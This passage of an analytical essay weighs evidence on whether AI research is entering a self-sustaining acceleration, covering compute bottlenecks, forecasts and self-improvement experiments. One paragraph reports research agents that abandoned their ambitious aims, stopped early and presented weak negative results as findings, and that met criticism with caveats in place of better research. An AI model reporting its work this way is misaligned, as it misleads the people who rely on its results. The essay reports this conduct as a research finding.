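*F* is effective research effort, *K* is computing for experiments, *L* is the work of people and AI researchers, and *γ* is the weight on computing. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is high if careful thought can replace many experiments, and low if every idea needs a test that uses a lot of computing, however carefully researchers think it through.

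With equal weights and *σ* = 0.5, both exponents are −1:

```
F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)
```

If *K* and *L* both start at 1, so does *F*. Ten times as many researchers raise it to 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8. With unlimited researchers, the second term vanishes and *F* reaches 2, so they can at most double the output. Other elasticities give very different results:

| Research labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
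|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for an explosion when the amount of computing is fixed. If *σ* is above 1, *λ* must exceed *β*, as before. If *σ* is exactly 1, *λ* multiplied by labour's weight must exceed *β*, so the earlier example with *λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 0.5 no longer explodes at equal weights (0.35 is less than 0.5). If *σ* is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

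### Why the same data gave opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from AI companies' use of computing and staff. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and checked how the ratio of computing to staff changed as the relative prices of the two changed.

The first version counts raw computing and gives *σ* = 2.58, so labour can easily replace computing. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a company could run, and gives *σ* = −0.10. Although *σ* cannot be negative in the model, this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

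The difference comes from whether the price is measured per hour of computing or per full-scale experiment. If an hour of computing falls to a tenth of its price while the largest models come to need 100 times as much computing, a full-scale experiment costs ten times more. Over this period, companies shifted their spending from wages to computing. If the hourly price is the right measure, they bought more computing because it had become cheaper and was a good substitute for labor. If the price per experiment is the right measure, they spent more on computing because it had become more expensive and they could not do without it.

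Which view is right depends partly on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is always good enough, companies can run more experiments, but the second estimate doesn't change. The bottleneck would ease if AI researchers learned to draw reliable conclusions from ever smaller experiments. In one modest example, changes that Karpathy's agent found on a 12-layer model also improved a 24-layer one.

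The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments a company could run constant, which is a serious problem for the version that depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap between their figures is very large. A company could get a much better answer by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive.

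A successful AI company can also relieve the bottleneck by spending its extra revenue on more computers, but building data centres takes longer than copying software. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, calculates that growth could become explosive once AI automates 13% of tasks. Its formula sets *σ* to 1, which rules out a hard bottleneck. The article treats such bottlenecks as important, but shows that automating new tasks fast enough could offset them.

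### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to three numbers, which must multiply to more than 1:

```
return to       research effort gained      index points gained
research    ×   per index point         ×   from better algorithms   >  1
   1        ×          ?                ×          6.5
```

The first number is 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. The third is about 6.5 because making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

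The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain, or 9% per point. Passing the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase in research effort over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but is getting stronger.

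That conclusion is fragile. The figure for algorithms is a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold progress a year for the whole process. Using that estimate lowers the threshold to 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But the fourfold gain is almost certainly too high, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Mythos Preview. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort were now growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would double to 31%.

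Even a real acceleration could be temporary. As with the Gemini kernel, improving one part of training saves less as the other parts come to make up most of the cost. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Some algorithms also help only in larger models, so their benefits would run out if companies stopped expanding their training runs. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" as AI uses up the improvements it is best at finding. A spurt could look just like compounding while it lasts.

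In a note for METR, two people who co-wrote the paper say they do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. Models improve through more training compute as well as better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, then algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times.

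Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. Cotra gives them equal importance and sets *σ* to 1, so labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each researcher would have to do everything ten times as fast, which is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

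The estimate helps test the bottleneck models. With *σ* = 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could more than double research effort, so a two- to threefold gain from AI labour alone would be nearly impossible. If METR is right about the cause, the bottleneck at Anthropic must be milder than these settings imply. But Tadepalli's objection applies too, since some of the gain may come from extra computing for experiments.

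Cotra then extrapolates that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it assumes that the acceleration will compound. Her own argument gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at the doubled rate. We also can't tell from one doubling whether the next will come sooner. The doubling is still important evidence, because the 9% estimate rests on a survey from the spring, and the loop may have strengthened since then.

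Forecasters have responded very differently to METR's finding. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every member of the AI Futures Project team now expects that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish member, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Later in November, in a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20% (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026).

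### From proof checkers to self-judgement

An acceleration could also be confined to certain skills. The loop needs only the *narrow* skills that improve algorithms, not the *broad* ones that other work requires. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 10% to narrow skills, but adds only 5% to broad skills the first time and half the previous gain each time after that. Narrow skills can then keep growing and sustain the loop indefinitely, while broad skills never rise more than 10% in total. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in work that is easy to check.

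Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's judgement of its own work, the weakest. In their survey, systems with stronger evaluators showed stronger self-improvement. The cases so far fit roughly between those two ends:

| Evaluator | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or exact calculation | AlphaEvolve's 4×4 matrix method | People may have asked for the wrong thing |
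| Test on the real system | Running time of a GPU kernel | The test covers only some inputs |
| Simulator or formula | Cache policies, chip layouts | It differs from the real system |
| Human experts | Conference reviewers | They are slow, and they disagree |
| Another AI model | Judges of AI-written papers | It may share the writer's biases |
| The same model | A model revising its own answer | It has the same blind spots as the author |

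The order in the middle is loose, because a good simulator can be more reliable than a hurried expert. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

In the best-known result on weak feedback, Huang and colleagues found that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. For example, if a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, then on review fixes four wrong answers but changes eight right ones to wrong, its score falls to 66. The model has no new information on the second attempt, so whatever misled it the first time can mislead it again.

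Chen and colleagues add that self-correction works better when the model can compare its answer with an explicit requirement, such as a word limit. They also describe a study of literary translation with nine models, in which revision mostly improved fluency and style, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy. Most newer systems therefore let the model check its answer against something external, such as the result of running its code.

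### A team made of copies of one model

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tried to get more out of self-judgement by organising copies of one model into a team. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, as worker, manager and judge. Each cycle had two stages:

1. The model wrote a plan for a team of its copies, setting out what each would do, in what order, and what it would report back. The team carried out a research task, and the model compared the result with its best earlier one and revised the plan.
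2. The team ran the best plan for each task 18 times. The model ranked the results, and the researchers trained it on its 15 favourites, with the plan removed from the original request.

The tasks were open-ended projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the final work but did not influence the loop. On three tasks kept out of training, they preferred the new model's work to the original's in 54% of judgements after one cycle and 70% after two. Agreement between the model's own verdicts and theirs also rose from 73% to 93%, although the model had no training as a judge.

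In a comparison close to a swap test, the original model carried out plans from both versions, and the external judges preferred the results of the newer version's plans 64% of the time. The model had therefore become better at writing plans, which is part of the improver's job. The comparison is imperfect because each version had developed its plans with its own workers and judge.

The gains on public benchmarks are less impressive than they first appear:

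| | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers, average score out of 10 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| Papers finished | 31 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Average score of finished papers | 3.07 | 2.88 |
| Research reports, average score out of 1 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| Reports finished | 60 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
| Average score of finished reports | 0.105 | 0.088 |
| Command-line tasks passed | 37.5% | 35.2% |
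| Software bugs fixed | 62.6% | 61.1% |

Both research scores rose because the model finished more often, and unfinished work scores zero. There is no sign that the finished work got better. Its average score fell slightly, though the extra papers may have been on harder topics. Scores on the two coding benchmarks, which have the most reliable tests, did not improve.

Much of what the model learned was to use an ability it already had, which is useful but closer to forming a good habit than to learning new science. The original model almost never delegated work unless told to, while the final one did so in 87 of 110 runs. When the researchers told both the original and the first-cycle model to organise a team, the first-cycle model won only 53.5% of the comparisons.

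*RSI-Env* (2026) also reports gains without feedback from a benchmark. Each new version of Qwen3.8-27B and its harness ran the next round of improvement. The system's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 65.2% to 73.2%. Its score on a mathematics contest rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, which is one more correct answer out of 30. The system had trouble keeping its gains in one skill while it improved another.

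### Research agents without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led study, tested agents on research that has no automatic score. The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, internet access, computing for experiments and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

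The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like those in the original work, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished early, with less than half of the model budget spent.

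A missing evaluator only partly explains this failure. The agents had AI reviewers assess their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems that the human graders later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. An evaluator can reject a bad paper, but the agent still has to think of a better experiment. A search like AlphaEvolve's can make up for poor ideas by trying thousands of them, but this is impractical when each attempt takes days.

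The result contrasts with the agents' success in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, where people had written scoring rules. The Princeton-led study had only two cases. Its graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. No human team attempted the same questions in six days. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness produced nearly all the same failures, so the harness probably didn't cause them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

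### Whether choosing a problem has a test

The agents in that study were given a good question. Chen and colleagues divide the choice of a research direction into deciding what deserves to be evaluated and checking whether the chosen direction worked. The check may have a strong or weak evaluator, but their ranking does not cover the decision about what to evaluate.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. The kind of research the agent did also depended on how people had described the field in one or two sentences. Another benchmark, *rTaste* (2026), tests judgement in the early stages of research.

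Problem choice can be tested, because a good choice eventually leads to results that other people use, but the test is slow and noisy. Suppose 30% of the directions that people choose lead to such results, and 40% of those that an AI chooses. A standard statistical test would need about 350 directions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each chose 20 directions a year, that would take almost 18 years.

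Comparisons with past decisions provide evidence sooner. Anthropic, for example, compared Claude's suggestions with wrong choices its researchers had made. But these comparisons mostly test the next step in an existing project, and cannot show what would have resulted from pursuing a question that nobody asked.

### Whether AI research can carry every other field

Patel thinks these obstacles will soon matter much less. He argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, because it has progressed rapidly in fields with checkable answers. These automated researchers would then improve AI so much that it would equal the best experts in every field by 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly predicted in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* that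 automated AI research would soon lead to solutions in robotics and large advances across the sciences.

The argument requires only that AI research be checkable enough for agents to discover better ways of learning, which would then work in fields where tests are scarce. Much of AI research has quick tests, such as measuring a model's error after five minutes of training. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would be useful in fields where examples are expensive.

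In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that recent gains in coding and mathematics are to be expected, because they come from reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. These gains don't show that models are improving at the other things they would need to do to drive their own development. Salvaggio relies heavily on the Princeton-led study, which shows agents failing at those other things, although two cases can't show that the failure will last.

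He also argues that a closed loop converges, because copies of one model have the same training. He compares feeding their output back to them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The comparison fits a model that revises its answers with no outside information. It fits AlphaEvolve less well, because AlphaEvolve keeps a varied pool of programs and gets new information from every test. Lee and colleagues' team of copies also improved over two cycles using only its own judgement, though mainly by finishing more work. The objection is strongest for a system that both chooses its own tasks and judges them.

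The direct evidence on transfer is mixed. Habits that Hyperagents developed while reviewing papers also helped it grade mathematics, but the advantage mostly disappeared over a longer run. Lee and colleagues' model became a better judge without being trained to judge, but did not get better at coding. These experiments involved small models or changes to a harness, so they are weak evidence of what a company could achieve by training a large model. A more direct test would train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks, then have experts compare its work on open-ended projects with the original's, without knowing which was which.

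Even skills that transfer perfectly would not make physical trials faster, and a new chip would still take months to manufacture. Some simulations are nearly as slow. Lee and colleagues cite a fusion study that can take over 120 million processor-hours, or more than 50 days on 100,000 processors.

Better judgement could still save a lot of time by reducing the number of trials. A team that needs ten trials of a year each to find a working design would finish in two years instead of ten if it chose well enough to need only two. That depends on picking promising experiments and abandoning bad ones early, which the agents in the Princeton-led study did poorly.
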